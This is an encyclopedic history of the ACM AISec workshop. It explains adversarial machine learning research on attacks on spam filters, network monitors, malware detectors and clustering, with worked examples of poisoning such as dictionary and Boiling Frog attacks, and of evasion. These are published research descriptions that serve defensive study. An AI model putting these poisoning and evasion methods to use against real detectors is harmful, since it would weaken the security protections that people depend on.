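# The ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec): its history and changing subjects, 2008 to 2026

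## What is the AISec workshop, and why was it founded?

The ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, or AISec, is a one-day research meeting on the overlap between computer security and machine learning. It has been held every year since 2008 alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), a leading conference in the field. Some of its papers use learning systems for security work, for instance to detect spam, malicious software (malware) or network break-ins. Others study attacks that try to fool a learning system, corrupt its training or extract private information from it. The programme in AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026), the site of the latest edition, divided the day the same way, with AI for security and privacy in the morning and the security and privacy of AI in the afternoon. Each half had a keynote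 lecture, four ten-minute talks and a poster session.

A research institute and another workshop have nearly the same name as AISec but are unrelated to it. Fraunhofer AISEC is a German institute for applied and integrated security. AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) lists a paper by a Fraunhofer AISEC team among those at that year's workshop. NGEN-AI's *International Workshop on Security for AI Systems and AI for Systems Security* (2026), also called AISEC 2026, is a newer event that accompanied a conference in Trento, Italy, in September 2026.

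### A workshop beside a conference

The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is an international society of computing researchers and professionals, with special interest groups for particular fields. The flagship annual conference of its security group, SIGSAC, is the Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). SIGSAC's *ACM Computer and Communications Security Conference (CCS), 1993 onwards* lists a meeting in Fairfax, Virginia, first, and the conference had reached its 33rd edition by 2026.

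In most sciences, a researcher's reputation rests on journal articles, but computing researchers publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, as Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, a guide for universities. These conferences often accept fewer than 20% of submitted papers. Hiring and promotion committees therefore count a full paper at CCS as a finished publication of high standing.

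A workshop is smaller and narrower than a conference. In *SIG Conferences*, ACM uses "workshop" for a focused event of 100 people or fewer and "conference" for one of 300 or more. The same guidance recommends workshops for trying out a new subject, because organizers can see how good the submissions are and how much interest there is before they commit to anything larger. Holding a workshop alongside an established conference makes it cheaper to attend and exposes it to people who are likely to be interested. Some workshops grow into conferences, but AISec has remained a workshop through nineteen editions.

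AISec's proceedings are archival, meaning that they form a permanent, citable record, so a team that publishes a result there cannot later bring substantially the same paper to the main conference, ACM CCS. CCS rejects submissions that overlap with papers from any workshop with published proceedings, and AISec's organizers refuse papers that substantially overlap with published work. *Guidelines about Workshops*, from the ACM's programming-languages group, SIGPLAN, describes two kinds of workshop. In one, a committee reviews the submissions, and any proceedings go into the ACM Digital Library, where the papers count as published. In the other, authors talk about work in progress, nothing enters the library, and they remain free to submit the full paper elsewhere.

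One reason to make that trade is a better chance of acceptance. The computer scientist Michael Ernst advised colleagues that workshops accept a larger share of papers and suit people at the start of a research career, though his *Choosing a venue* (2006) recommends conferences on nearly every other count. AISec accepted nine of its 20 submissions in 2008 and 18 of 72 in 2024, according to ACM's *AISec '24* (2024) for the later figure. It has become much harder to get into, but is still easier than the conferences that Amato and colleagues have in mind. Another reason is timing. In 2026 CCS sent its second round of decisions on 17 July and AISec's deadline was 24 July, so researchers had a week to revise a rejected paper and submit it to AISec.

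AISec also accepts kinds of paper that CCS does not. CCS excludes surveys and "systematization of knowledge" papers, which organize earlier research. AISec invites systematization papers, position papers that argue for a view or list open problems, and, since 2026, papers whose contribution is a new benchmark. An AISec paper is formally reviewed and becomes part of the permanent literature. It carries less weight on a CV than a CCS paper, but this does not show how influential any one paper has been.

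### Classifiers and their opponents

Most of the systems in AISec's early papers are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail, or malware and harmless software. To build a classifier, engineers collect training data, which are examples labeled with the correct category. Instead of writing rules by hand, they use a learning algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs fit those labels. They then run the classifier on test data, examples held back from training, to estimate how well it will sort new inputs.

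A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm about something harmless, such as a job offer sent to the spam folder. A false negative is a miss, such as a virus that the scanner lets through. The two are hard to balance in security work because attacks are often rare. If a monitor checks a million network connections a day, ten of which are attacks, and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones, its operators face about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm reduces the false alarms but lets more attacks through.

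Evaluating a classifier on test data assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. More precisely, it assumes that the training examples, the test examples and all later inputs are independent draws from the same probability distribution. If so, the error rate on a large enough test set is a fair estimate of the future error rate. This assumption never holds perfectly, since language, software and network traffic all change over time. An opponent violates it more seriously by looking for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which makes the distribution of inputs depend on the classifier itself. If the defender switches to a better classifier, the opponent changes the inputs again. A low error rate on past data therefore gives little assurance about future attacks.

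For example, suppose a simple spam filter has learned a weight for each word: +3 for "prize", +2 for "transfer", and −1 each for "meeting", "agenda" and "regards". The filter adds up the weights and blocks any message that scores 3 or more. A message with "prize" and "transfer" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the other three words at the bottom, the score falls to 2 and the filter lets the message through with its offer unchanged.

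This is evasion, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes an input so that the model misjudges it. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data instead. The same spammer might send thousands of junk messages full of "meeting" and "agenda". Once recipients mark them as spam and the filter retrains on them, those words count against a message, and the filter starts to remove ordinary office mail. A privacy attack aims to learn something the model's owner meant to keep confidential. The attacker may work out from the model's answers whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference), or collect enough answers to build a copy of the model (model extraction).

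### The founding in 2008

Spam had made these problems visible before AISec existed. By the mid-2000s mail providers relied on filters that learned from examples, and spammers had good reason to study them. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), treated the contest as a game and designed a classifier that takes the spammer's best response into account. A year later, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured how well the padding trick works against real types of filter. Researchers had also begun to meet on the wider subject. In December 2007 the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) hosted a workshop on learning in adversarial environments for computer security. A workshop in Genoa on computational intelligence in security, whose call for papers appeared in InfoSec News' *CFP CISIS 2008* (2008), ended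 three days before the first AISec began.

Similar meetings had come before AISec, but its founders gave the subject a regular place at one of the security field's main conferences. Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon chaired the first edition, and its stated mission was closer collaboration between the security and AI communities. Security researchers were used to reasoning about a determined opponent, but many used off-the-shelf learning algorithms. Machine learning researchers understood the algorithms but mostly tested them on fixed datasets that nobody was trying to manipulate. Five years later, *Summary/overview for artificial intelligence and security (AISec'13)* (Nelson, Dimitrakakis and Shi, 2013) still described the workshop as a forum for the security, privacy, AI and learning communities, and as a chance to present "the unique needs of these problems" to the last two.

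The first AISec met on Monday 27 October 2008 in Alexandria, Virginia, the day before the main conference opened. ACM CCS's *Conference Program* (2008) lists it from nine to five, at the same time as four other workshops, on formal methods, quality of protection, privacy and digital rights management. None of those four had AI in its title. By contrast, ACM CCS's *Co-located and Sponsor Events* (2025) lists separate workshops on deepfakes, trustworthy machine learning and the security of large AI models on a single day in Taipei.

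### What counted as "security and AI"

dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, lists seven research papers, two position papers and two keynotes for the first AISec workshop (*1st AISecCCS 2008*). The papers and keynotes have very little in common.

Waseem Daher and Ran Canetti wrote about a generalized CAPTCHA. An ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as a line of distorted letters, that a computer can set and mark but cannot easily solve. Daher and Canetti dropped the requirement that a computer be able to mark the answer, and required only that people answer consistently and that machines be unable to predict their answers. Such puzzles could protect passwords stored on a laptop, because a thief trying millions of guesses would need a person to answer a puzzle for each one. The paper involves AI only in that the scheme depends on tasks computers cannot do.

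Patrick Kelley and colleagues used machine learning to help people with their own privacy settings. Users of a location-sharing service have to set rules for who may see their location and when, and they tend to get these rules wrong. If a learning system took over the rules entirely, users could no longer read or change them. Kelley and colleagues therefore proposed a system in which users comment on individual decisions. The system uses those comments to suggest small changes to the rules, and users accept or refuse each change.

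Krishnendu Chatterjee, Luca de Alfaro and Ian Pye studied reputation on sites that many people edit, where contributors gain reputation if their text survives and lose it if others undo their work. No classifier is involved, but anyone can manipulate the score by opening several accounts and having them approve one another's edits. Chatterjee and colleagues designed a reputation calculation under which such a group of accounts gains nothing unless it does useful work.

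The other research papers were more typical of a security conference. Josep Lluis Berral and colleagues had machines across a network learn to recognise floods of hostile traffic and share what they observed, to stop an attack before it overwhelmed its target. One paper used data compression to detect malware, and another derived signatures for worms (malware that spreads by itself) from their activity. A fourth, by Marius Kloft and colleagues, automated the choice of measurements for a system that detects abnormal behaviour.

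In one of the two position papers, Rachel Greenstadt and Jacob Beal proposed that personal devices recognise their owners continuously from appearance and behaviour, as people recognise each other, instead of asking for a password. In the other, Marco Barreno and seven co-authors listed open problems in the security of learning. It was the only one of the nine papers wholly about attacks on learning systems, a subject that later took up much of the workshop. The keynotes also differed widely in subject. Christopher Clifton spoke on private and secure machine learning, and Carl Landwehr on the relation between cyber security and AI in general.

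In 2008, "security and AI" covered almost any overlap between the two fields, including puzzles that defeat AI and reputation scores that involve hardly any AI. That breadth suited a workshop meant to bring people from both fields together, but it also meant the first edition had no central question.

### Nineteen editions and a change of name

The dates below come from dblp's *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)* up to 2023 and from the workshop's own sites after that.

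| Year | Edition | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1st | Alexandria, Virginia | 27 October |
| 2009 | 2nd | Chicago | 9 November |
| 2010 | 3rd | Chicago | 8 October |
| 2011 | 4th | Chicago | 21 October |
| 2012 | 5th | Raleigh, North Carolina | 19 October |
| 2013 | 6th | Berlin | 4 November |
| 2014 | 7th | Scottsdale, Arizona | 7 November |
| 2015 | 8th | Denver | 16 October |
| 2016 | 9th | Vienna | 28 October |
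| 2017 | 10th | Dallas | 3 November |
| 2018 | 11th | Toronto | 19 October |
| 2019 | 12th | London | 15 November |
| 2020 | 13th | Online | 13 November |
| 2021 | 14th | Online (hosted from South Korea) | 15 November |
| 2022 | 15th | Los Angeles | 11 November |
| 2023 | 16th | Copenhagen | 30 November |
| 2024 | 17th | Salt Lake City | 18 October |
| 2025 | 18th | Taipei | 17 October |
| 2026 | 19th | The Hague | 15 November |

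AISec is held in the same place as CCS. The first five editions were in the United States, the first outside it was in Berlin, and the first in Asia that people could attend in person was in Taipei.

The workshop's name varied in its early years. A library record lists the first volume (ACM, 2008) as *Proceedings of the 1st ACM workshop on Workshop on AISec*, which repeats "workshop" and leaves the acronym unexpanded. In dblp, the full title is "Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence" up to 2012 and "Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security" from 2013, except in 2014, when the volume's title mistakenly used "Artificial Intelligent and Security". The word order more likely changed to match the acronym, which had put AI first from the start, than to reflect a shift of interest from security towards AI.

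In ACM's front matter for the 2024 workshop, the chairs welcome readers to the "16th" workshop, but their next sentence says it has run alongside CCS for 17 consecutive years. Seventeen is correct and matches the workshop's own site, AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024). The 16th was the previous year's workshop in Copenhagen. The welcome in ACM's *AISec'20* (2020) has almost the same wording, with 13 in both places, so the 2024 chairs probably reused an older text and updated only one of the two numbers.

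## How did the early papers define an attack on a learning system?

*Open problems in the security of learning* (Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues, 2008), a position paper at the first AISec, came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. It proposed that researchers find bounds on how far an attacker can influence a learner, establish what different kinds of information and influence are worth to an attacker, and develop techniques for learning securely. Two years earlier, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) had sorted attacks on learning systems into types and analysed one attack mathematically.

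The group gave a much fuller account at later workshops. J. D. Tygar, one of its members, gave an invited talk in 2010, which Huang, Joseph and colleagues expanded into a sixteen-page paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for the 2011 workshop. The paper's title is now the usual name of the field.

### The three axes

Huang and colleagues classify attacks along three axes, which they call influence, security violation and specificity.

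Influence describes whether the attacker can change the training data. A causative attack, such as poisoning, changes the training data and therefore the classifier. In an exploratory attack, the attacker only sends inputs to the trained classifier and perhaps observes how it labels them. Evasion is the most studied exploratory attack, but the category also includes probing a classifier for information.

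The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the harm they do, which it calls the security violation. In an integrity attack, something harmful passes as harmless (a false negative). In an availability attack, the classifier makes so many errors, mostly false positives, that it becomes useless. In a privacy attack, the attacker uses the system's responses to learn confidential information about its users or training data. The 2006 version of the taxonomy had only integrity and availability. Huang and colleagues added privacy and gave it a section, mostly about differential privacy.

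Specificity describes how narrowly an attack is aimed. A targeted attack aims at one input or a few, such as a single email that a rival company is about to send. In an indiscriminate attack, any failure across a broad class of inputs will satisfy the attacker. The axis is continuous, and many attacks have versions at both ends.

### Published attacks of each type

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), the group's journal article, classified existing attacks under this scheme. One of these, a causative integrity attack by James Newsome and colleagues, worked against Polygraph, which learned signatures for malware that keeps changing its form. The attackers put the same meaningless feature into every malicious sample that Polygraph trained on, so the signature it learned required that feature. They then left the feature out of their malware, which no longer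 matched the signature.

Chung and Mok's "allergy attack" was causative too, but aimed at availability. It targeted Autograph, which looked for machines that behaved as if infected and wrote blocking rules from the traffic they sent. The attacker's machine scanned the network, as an infected machine would, then sent packets that resembled requests for a legitimate service. Autograph learned a rule that blocked the service for everyone.

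Padding spam with innocent words, as in the previous section's example, is an exploratory integrity attack. So is the mimicry attack that Kymie Tan and colleagues devised against an intrusion detector called stide. Stide examined a program's requests to the operating system, in order and a few at a time, and raised an alarm at any short sequence it had not encountered in normal use. Tan and colleagues rewrote two known exploits so that every short sequence stide examined also occurred in normal use.

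On privacy, Huang and colleagues cite a result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim. An attacker asks a private database for the totals of many different subsets of its records, and can reconstruct nearly the whole database if the answers contain too little random noise.

For exploratory availability attacks, Barreno and colleagues could list only ordinary denial-of-service floods, which do not involve a learner. They suspected that an attacker with no control over training would find easier ways to shut a system down. But they imagined two attacks that would exploit the learner. In one, the attacker fakes intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate machine, so that a learning system blocks that machine. In the other, the attacker sends a mail filter so many pictures that its slow image analysis delays all the other mail.

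Most of these attacks were researchers' demonstrations. According to Huang and colleagues, spammers' known attacks on working filters were mainly exploratory integrity attacks, in which they disguised or padded their messages. The group's case studies instead show possible causative attacks, which it chose to study because they were specific to learning systems and might do more damage.

### A game between attacker and defender

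The Berkeley papers describe the contest as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know that choice, then chooses one procedure for tampering with the training data and another for tampering with later inputs. The algorithm produces a classifier from the training data, and the classifier labels the later inputs. An exploratory attacker can tamper only with the later inputs.

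Barreno and colleagues scored the game by summing the defender's loss on every input, which depends on the input's true label and the label the classifier gives it. In an integrity attack the high losses fall on false negatives, and in an availability attack they fall on false positives. A targeted attack concentrates the loss on a few inputs. The influence axis therefore determines which moves the attacker can make, and the other two axes determine what the attacker gains. For most systems they did not calculate the best strategy for either side, and the game was mainly useful for making researchers state their assumptions about the attacker.

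The first of those assumptions concerns what the attacker knows, which may include the learning algorithm, the features it uses (the measurements that represent each input, such as which words an email contains) and the training data. Huang and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. Features may stay secret in some systems, though many are standard. Secrecy is most plausible for the training data, which an organization may already protect for other reasons. They also warn against assuming that the attacker knows too much. An attacker who knows everything can reconstruct the classifier exactly, and designing a defence for that case may be needlessly pessimistic.

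The paper offers two models of the attacker's capability. In the insertion model, the attacker can add only a limited number of data points but can give them any content. A spammer, for example, can write any message but can send only so many. In the alteration model, the attacker can change every data point, but only by a limited amount. This suits network monitoring, where each data point records the traffic in one time slot, which always includes other people's traffic.

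The application also limits what an attacker can do. A spammer controls the body of a message but not all of its routing information. It is hard to trick people into marking spam as legitimate, but easier to get them to mark a strange message as spam. In its spam study, the group therefore assumed that every poisoned message would be labeled as spam in the training data.

### Poisoning a spam filter

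In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by making it block legitimate mail. A user whose filter hides real messages may switch it off, and will then see the spammer's advertisements. A dishonest bidder could also use the attack to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's offer.

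SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. The score starts as s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do, and is then smoothed for words with little data. The filter combines the scores of a message's most informative words into one score for the message, also between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

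An attacker can change the score of a rare word much more easily than that of a common one. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0. If an attacker sends 100 spam messages containing the word, s rises to about 2% while h stays at 0.2%, and the score rises to 0.91. The same number of messages would raise the score of a word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages only from 0.20 to 0.23. Any given rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but most emails contain several rare words.

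In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack message does not change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's total. The most effective attack for someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore includes every possible word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this "dictionary attack" with a list of 98,568 English words and, in another version, with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. In a "focused attack", the attacker wants to block one particular email and includes only words that are probably in it.

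The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails, mostly derived from those of the energy company Enron. With 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages were enough to make the filter useless to most people. The Usenet list did more harm than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

The attack was larger than it sounds in the usual summary, that an attacker needs to control only 1% of the training messages, because each attack message was very long. Nelson and colleagues note that when attack messages made up 2% of the training messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A check on message length might have caught the attack, although they expected that attackers could adapt to such checks.

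The group's main defence was Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before accepting a new training message, the defender trains one classifier with it and one without, then tests both on a "quiz" set of labelled messages. The defender repeats this with several small training and quiz sets. If the new message lowers accuracy by much more than ordinary messages do, the defender discards it.

The table gives results from the 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues, for training sets of about 1,000 messages of which the attacker supplied 1%. Each figure is the percentage of legitimate messages that the filter labelled legitimate. For focused attacks, the figures cover only the targeted emails.

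| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused attack, half the target's words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused attack, all the target's words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary message, and the filter performed as well as it would have without an attack. RONI mostly failed against focused attacks, removing only 25% of the attack messages even when the attacker had guessed all the words. A focused attack targets one future email, which probably resembles nothing in the quiz set, so the test detects little harm. The 2011 workshop paper reports the success against dictionary attacks but omits this failure, so someone who read only that paper would think the defence worked better than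 its inventors found.

RONI also had drawbacks when nobody was attacking. It wrongly discarded about 3% of ordinary messages, although the share of spam that the filter caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary messages confuse the filter. Training took about a hundred times as long. The authors also worried that RONI would discard the first examples of a new kind of spam, which a filter needs to learn from.

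### Poisoning a network monitor

The other case study in the 2011 paper comes from *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). Its target was a detector for sudden surges of traffic, such as denial-of-service floods, on Abilene, an internet backbone for research in the United States. The detector measured the traffic volume on each of Abilene's 54 links and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. A few such directions described nearly all normal traffic, because the links tended to rise and fall together. The detector raised an alarm when a measurement had a large component outside those directions.

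The attacker plans to flood one route through the network. During the week when the detector collects its training data, the attacker sends varying amounts of junk traffic, or "chaff", along that route. The variation pulls PCA's main directions towards the route, so the later flood lies mostly within what the detector treats as normal.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds chaff at random, while a locally informed one can see the traffic on the link where the chaff enters. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know this much, but the case shows the limits of the method. Huang and colleagues report that one week of poisoning by a locally informed attacker, which raised average traffic on the links by 10%, increased the share of floods that went undetected from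 3.67% to 28%. The attack was still unreliable, because most floods set off the alarm.

Attackers could improve their odds further by adding chaff gradually. In this "Boiling Frog" attack, the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more each week. The detector retrains weekly, leaving out whatever it flagged the week before. Because each increase is small, much of the chaff goes unflagged and enters the next training set, which makes the detector more tolerant of the following week's chaff. In the experiments, the chaff grew by between 1% and 15% a week. At 5% or 15%, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. Slower growth took many weeks longer to have this effect but was harder to notice.

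PCA finds directions of high variance, and because variance depends on squared distances, a few extreme values can dominate it. The defence, a detector called Antidote, instead used the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the median. A few extreme values barely move a median, so an attacker would have to corrupt a large part of the data to shift the result. Huang and colleagues report that Antidote could reject poisoned data and was much less affected by outliers.

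### What it costs to move a mean

Experiments show how well particular attacks work, but cannot rule out a better one. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues calculated the best attack on a detector simple enough to make this possible. The detector takes the mean of its n training points and flags any new point farther than R from that mean. It adds the points it accepts to its training data and recalculates the mean. An attacker who wants it to accept a particular point far outside the boundary has to move the mean toward that point.

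The attacker's best move is always to add a point exactly on the boundary, on the side nearest the goal. The detector would reject anything farther out, and anything closer in would move the mean less. A point at distance R moves the mean by R divided by the new number of points. With n = 100, the first attack point moves the mean by R/101. The boundary moves with it, so the attacker can place the next point slightly farther out, which moves the mean by another R/102, and so on. After i points the mean has moved by

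R × (1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/(100 + i)).

The sum in brackets first exceeds 1 when i = 173, so it takes 173 points to move the mean by R. Moving it by 2R takes 643 points, by 3R 1,919, and by 5R about 14,800.

The number of attack points needed grows this fast because every accepted point stays in the training data, and the more points there are, the less the next one moves the mean. To move the mean by another R, the attacker has to multiply the size of the training set by e, or about 2.72. In the example it grows from 100 points to 273, then to 743, then to 2,019. Kloft and Laskov (2010) prove in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* that after i attack points the mean has moved by at most R × ln(1 + i/n). Moving it by D times R therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) points. For n = 100 and D = 1, this gives 172, one fewer than the exact answer.

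This favours the defender only if the detector keeps all its old data. Such a detector adapts more and more slowly to honest changes in the data, which is a serious fault in a network monitor. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors that keep the training set at a fixed size by removing old data whenever new data arrive. Under the simplest such rule, every attack point moves the mean by R/n. With n = 100, 100 points move it by R and 500 move it by 5R, so the number of points an attacker needs grows linearly with the distance instead of exponentially.

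They also found that the defender does better than in the original result if attack points make up only a fraction v of the new data, and the honest points all pass the detector and stay centred where they began. The honest points keep pulling the mean back, so on average it never moves farther than R × v/(1 − v), however long the attack lasts. This limit is about 0.05R when attack points are 5% of the new data, and 0.25R when they are 20%. For this detector, limiting the attacker's share of the training data is a much better defence than keeping every old data point.

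### How far later work solved the open problems

The 2008 paper called for bounds on what an attacker can do, and the results for the moving mean are bounds of that kind. For evasion, Huang and colleagues report a result that favours the attacker. If either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, one with no dents or holes, an attacker who can only submit inputs and see their labels can find a nearly ideal evasive input without reconstructing the classifier's boundary. The number of queries grows only as a polynomial in the number of features, but that could still be too many for a spam filter with hundreds of thousands of word features. However, a real spammer only needs a message that gets through and still advertises the product, even if it is far from ideal.

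*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proved a minimum number of queries that an attacker needs. This minimum rises with the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of the decision boundaries that a learning algorithm produces. The paper derives meaningful bounds for two scenarios, one of them a nearest-neighbour classifier on a simple two-dimensional distribution. These bounds are progress on the 2008 question, but they apply to much simpler settings than a working mail filter.

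The 2010 article also considered whether more complex models are safer. Some evidence suggested that they were, since a detector that examines longer sequences is harder to mimic. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) suggests that more complex models can be more vulnerable to poisoning. Under certain assumptions about the honest data, poisoners can manipulate a linear or logistic regression at will once it has at least 169 × (H/P)² parameters, even with training methods designed to resist outliers. Here H is the number of honest training points and P is the number of poisoned ones. If honest points outnumber poisoned ones by 100 to 1, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters.

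Most work on the value of an attacker's knowledge has studied one algorithm at a time. Research on focused attacks against SpamBayes measured how much each extra guessed word helped the attacker, and the study of the Abilene detector compared three levels of knowledge. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), extended poisoning to a more sophisticated type of classifier. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the training data. It concedes that this is usually unrealistic, but points out that a real attacker could collect and use similar data instead.

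Secure learning techniques, the remaining item on the 2008 list, made the least progress in the early years. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence against evasion. Later models have also made defences harder to test. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) points out that companies often change the models behind their online services without announcing it, so researchers cannot reliably reproduce an attack or compare two defences.

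### What the taxonomy left out

*FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risks to machine learning systems, still sorts attacks into causative and exploratory, and into integrity, availability and privacy, but it defines these terms more broadly. For example, the causative attacker in the Berkeley papers tampers with training data, and *FRAME* also includes attackers who alter the model itself.

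The early scheme covered the privacy of people in the training data but not theft of the model. The Berkeley papers discuss reverse engineering a classifier only as a step towards evading it. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) lists confidentiality as a goal alongside privacy, and *Wild Patterns* (2017) includes model extraction, in which an attacker tries to steal the model. *Wild Patterns* also covers backdoors in deep networks and classes them as poisoning attacks on integrity. The Berkeley game already allowed an attacker to tamper with both the training data and later inputs, as a backdoor requires, but neither of the group's case studies combined the two in that way.

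Exploratory availability, the nearly empty category, took longest to attract attention. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) still described such attacks as possible in some applications but of no current interest. In 2025 *FRAME* cited several studies of inputs designed to make a model run slowly, much like the flood of pictures that Barreno and colleagues had imagined.

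The most restrictive assumption was that a classifier has two labels, harmful and harmless. Barreno and colleagues made this assumption deliberately and left systems with more labels, or with numerical outputs, for later. With two labels, integrity corresponds to false negatives and availability to false positives. That correspondence does not hold for a program that recognises a thousand kinds of object, because mistaking one animal for another is neither a missed attack nor a false alarm. It is even less useful for a program that writes text.

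## How did work on spam, malware and intrusion detection develop?

The Berkeley taxonomy's two labels, harmful and harmless, suited the detectors that security teams already used. AISec has published work on such detectors since its first edition, when four of the nine papers dealt with hostile traffic, malware or abnormal behaviour. Later authors increasingly asked why detectors that do well in the laboratory do badly in use. Two reasons are evasion and concept drift, which is change over time in the data a model receives.

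### Spam and malware that keep changing

Comment spam consists of advertisements that programs post under blog articles and news stories. In *Robust detection of comment spam using entropy rate*, Kantchelian, Ma and colleagues (2012) based their detector on entropy rate, the average amount of new information that each further character adds to a text. Repetitive text has a low entropy rate because a reader could predict much of what comes next. A spammer who posts nearly the same advertisement under thousands of articles therefore produces text with a low entropy rate, and swapping a few words each time would hardly raise it.

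A year later an overlapping team, including Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar of the Berkeley group, turned to malware. *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) treated detection as a continuing task, in which the defender keeps retraining to produce a series of classifiers and the mix of programs in circulation changes between one classifier and the next. The usual method is to train and test a classifier only once.

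Elham Baqazi's course slides on *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, which share the paper's title, describe its main experiment. The team took a collection of malware labeled with the date each sample appeared and split it at mid-April into two periods of 60,000 samples each. They trained support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary, and required a false positive rate below 1%. They concluded that an evaluation must respect the order in which samples appeared and should avoid random cross-validation.

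Random cross-validation is a standard way to test a classifier. The researcher shuffles all the data, trains the classifier on one part, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts. If a new malware family first appears in May, shuffling puts some of its samples in the training data and others in the test data, so the classifier has already learned what the family looks like. A detector installed in April would not have been trained on any of those samples, so the test score overstates how well that detector would have done.

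Kantchelian and colleagues also proposed two changes to the design of detectors. The first was to train a separate classifier for each malware family and combine the results, so that a sudden campaign in one family would disturb only one part of the system. The second was to make the system respond reliably to analysts' corrections. Learning algorithms normally tolerate some errors on their training data, because some labels are wrong and a classifier that fits every example tends to do worse on new ones. But an analyst who has corrected a serious mistake expects the system not to repeat it. According to Baqazi, the paper proposed putting lists of known bad and known good files around the learning algorithm, so that these important cases always get the right label.

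### How a few samples can merge two malware families

Malware writers produce far more variants of the same program than analysts can examine one by one. Antivirus companies therefore use clustering algorithms, which group similar files without labels, and analysts then study each group. The files often come from public services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload files, so an attacker can add to the collection.

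In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Ariu and colleagues (2013) studied what such an attacker could do to single-linkage clustering, a method security researchers often used. The algorithm starts with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, measuring the distance between two clusters as the distance between their closest members. It stops when the closest remaining clusters are farther apart than a chosen cutoff.

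Because only the closest pair counts, an attacker can connect two clusters by adding samples between them. For example, six samples might lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, with a cutoff of 2.5.

1. The algorithm merges neighbours that are 1 apart, which gives one cluster from 0 to 2 and another from 6 to 8.
2. The gap between them is 4, which is more than the cutoff, so the algorithm stops with two clusters.
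3. The attacker adds one sample at position 4, which is 2 away from each cluster.
4. When the algorithm runs again, it merges the new sample with one cluster, and the enlarged cluster is now only 2 away from the other. It merges those as well, and all seven samples end up together.

To cross a wider gap, the attacker adds a row of samples. The number needed is the gap divided by the cutoff, rounded up, minus one, so a gap of 9 takes three samples. This number does not depend on the size of the clusters, so three samples could join two families with thousands of members each. By contrast, moving the mean of a large dataset, as in the Berkeley group's example, takes many points.

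Biggio and colleagues automated the search for samples that would bridge neighbouring clusters. At each step their program compared the midpoints of the gaps between clusters and added a sample at the one that would do the most damage. They tested the attack on 475 malware samples from 2010, described by six measurements of web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. Clustering initially produced about nine clusters. After the attacker had added 25 samples, or about 5%, it produced between 20 and 25. Samples added at random positions did no harm, because each became a cluster of its own.

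The number of clusters rose because the experiment let the algorithm choose a new cutoff after every added sample. It always chose the cutoff that gave the result closest to the original grouping, which a real system would not have. Once bridges had joined some clusters, a lower cutoff could separate them again, but it also broke other clusters into pieces. The attack worked even though this rule was meant to favour the defender.

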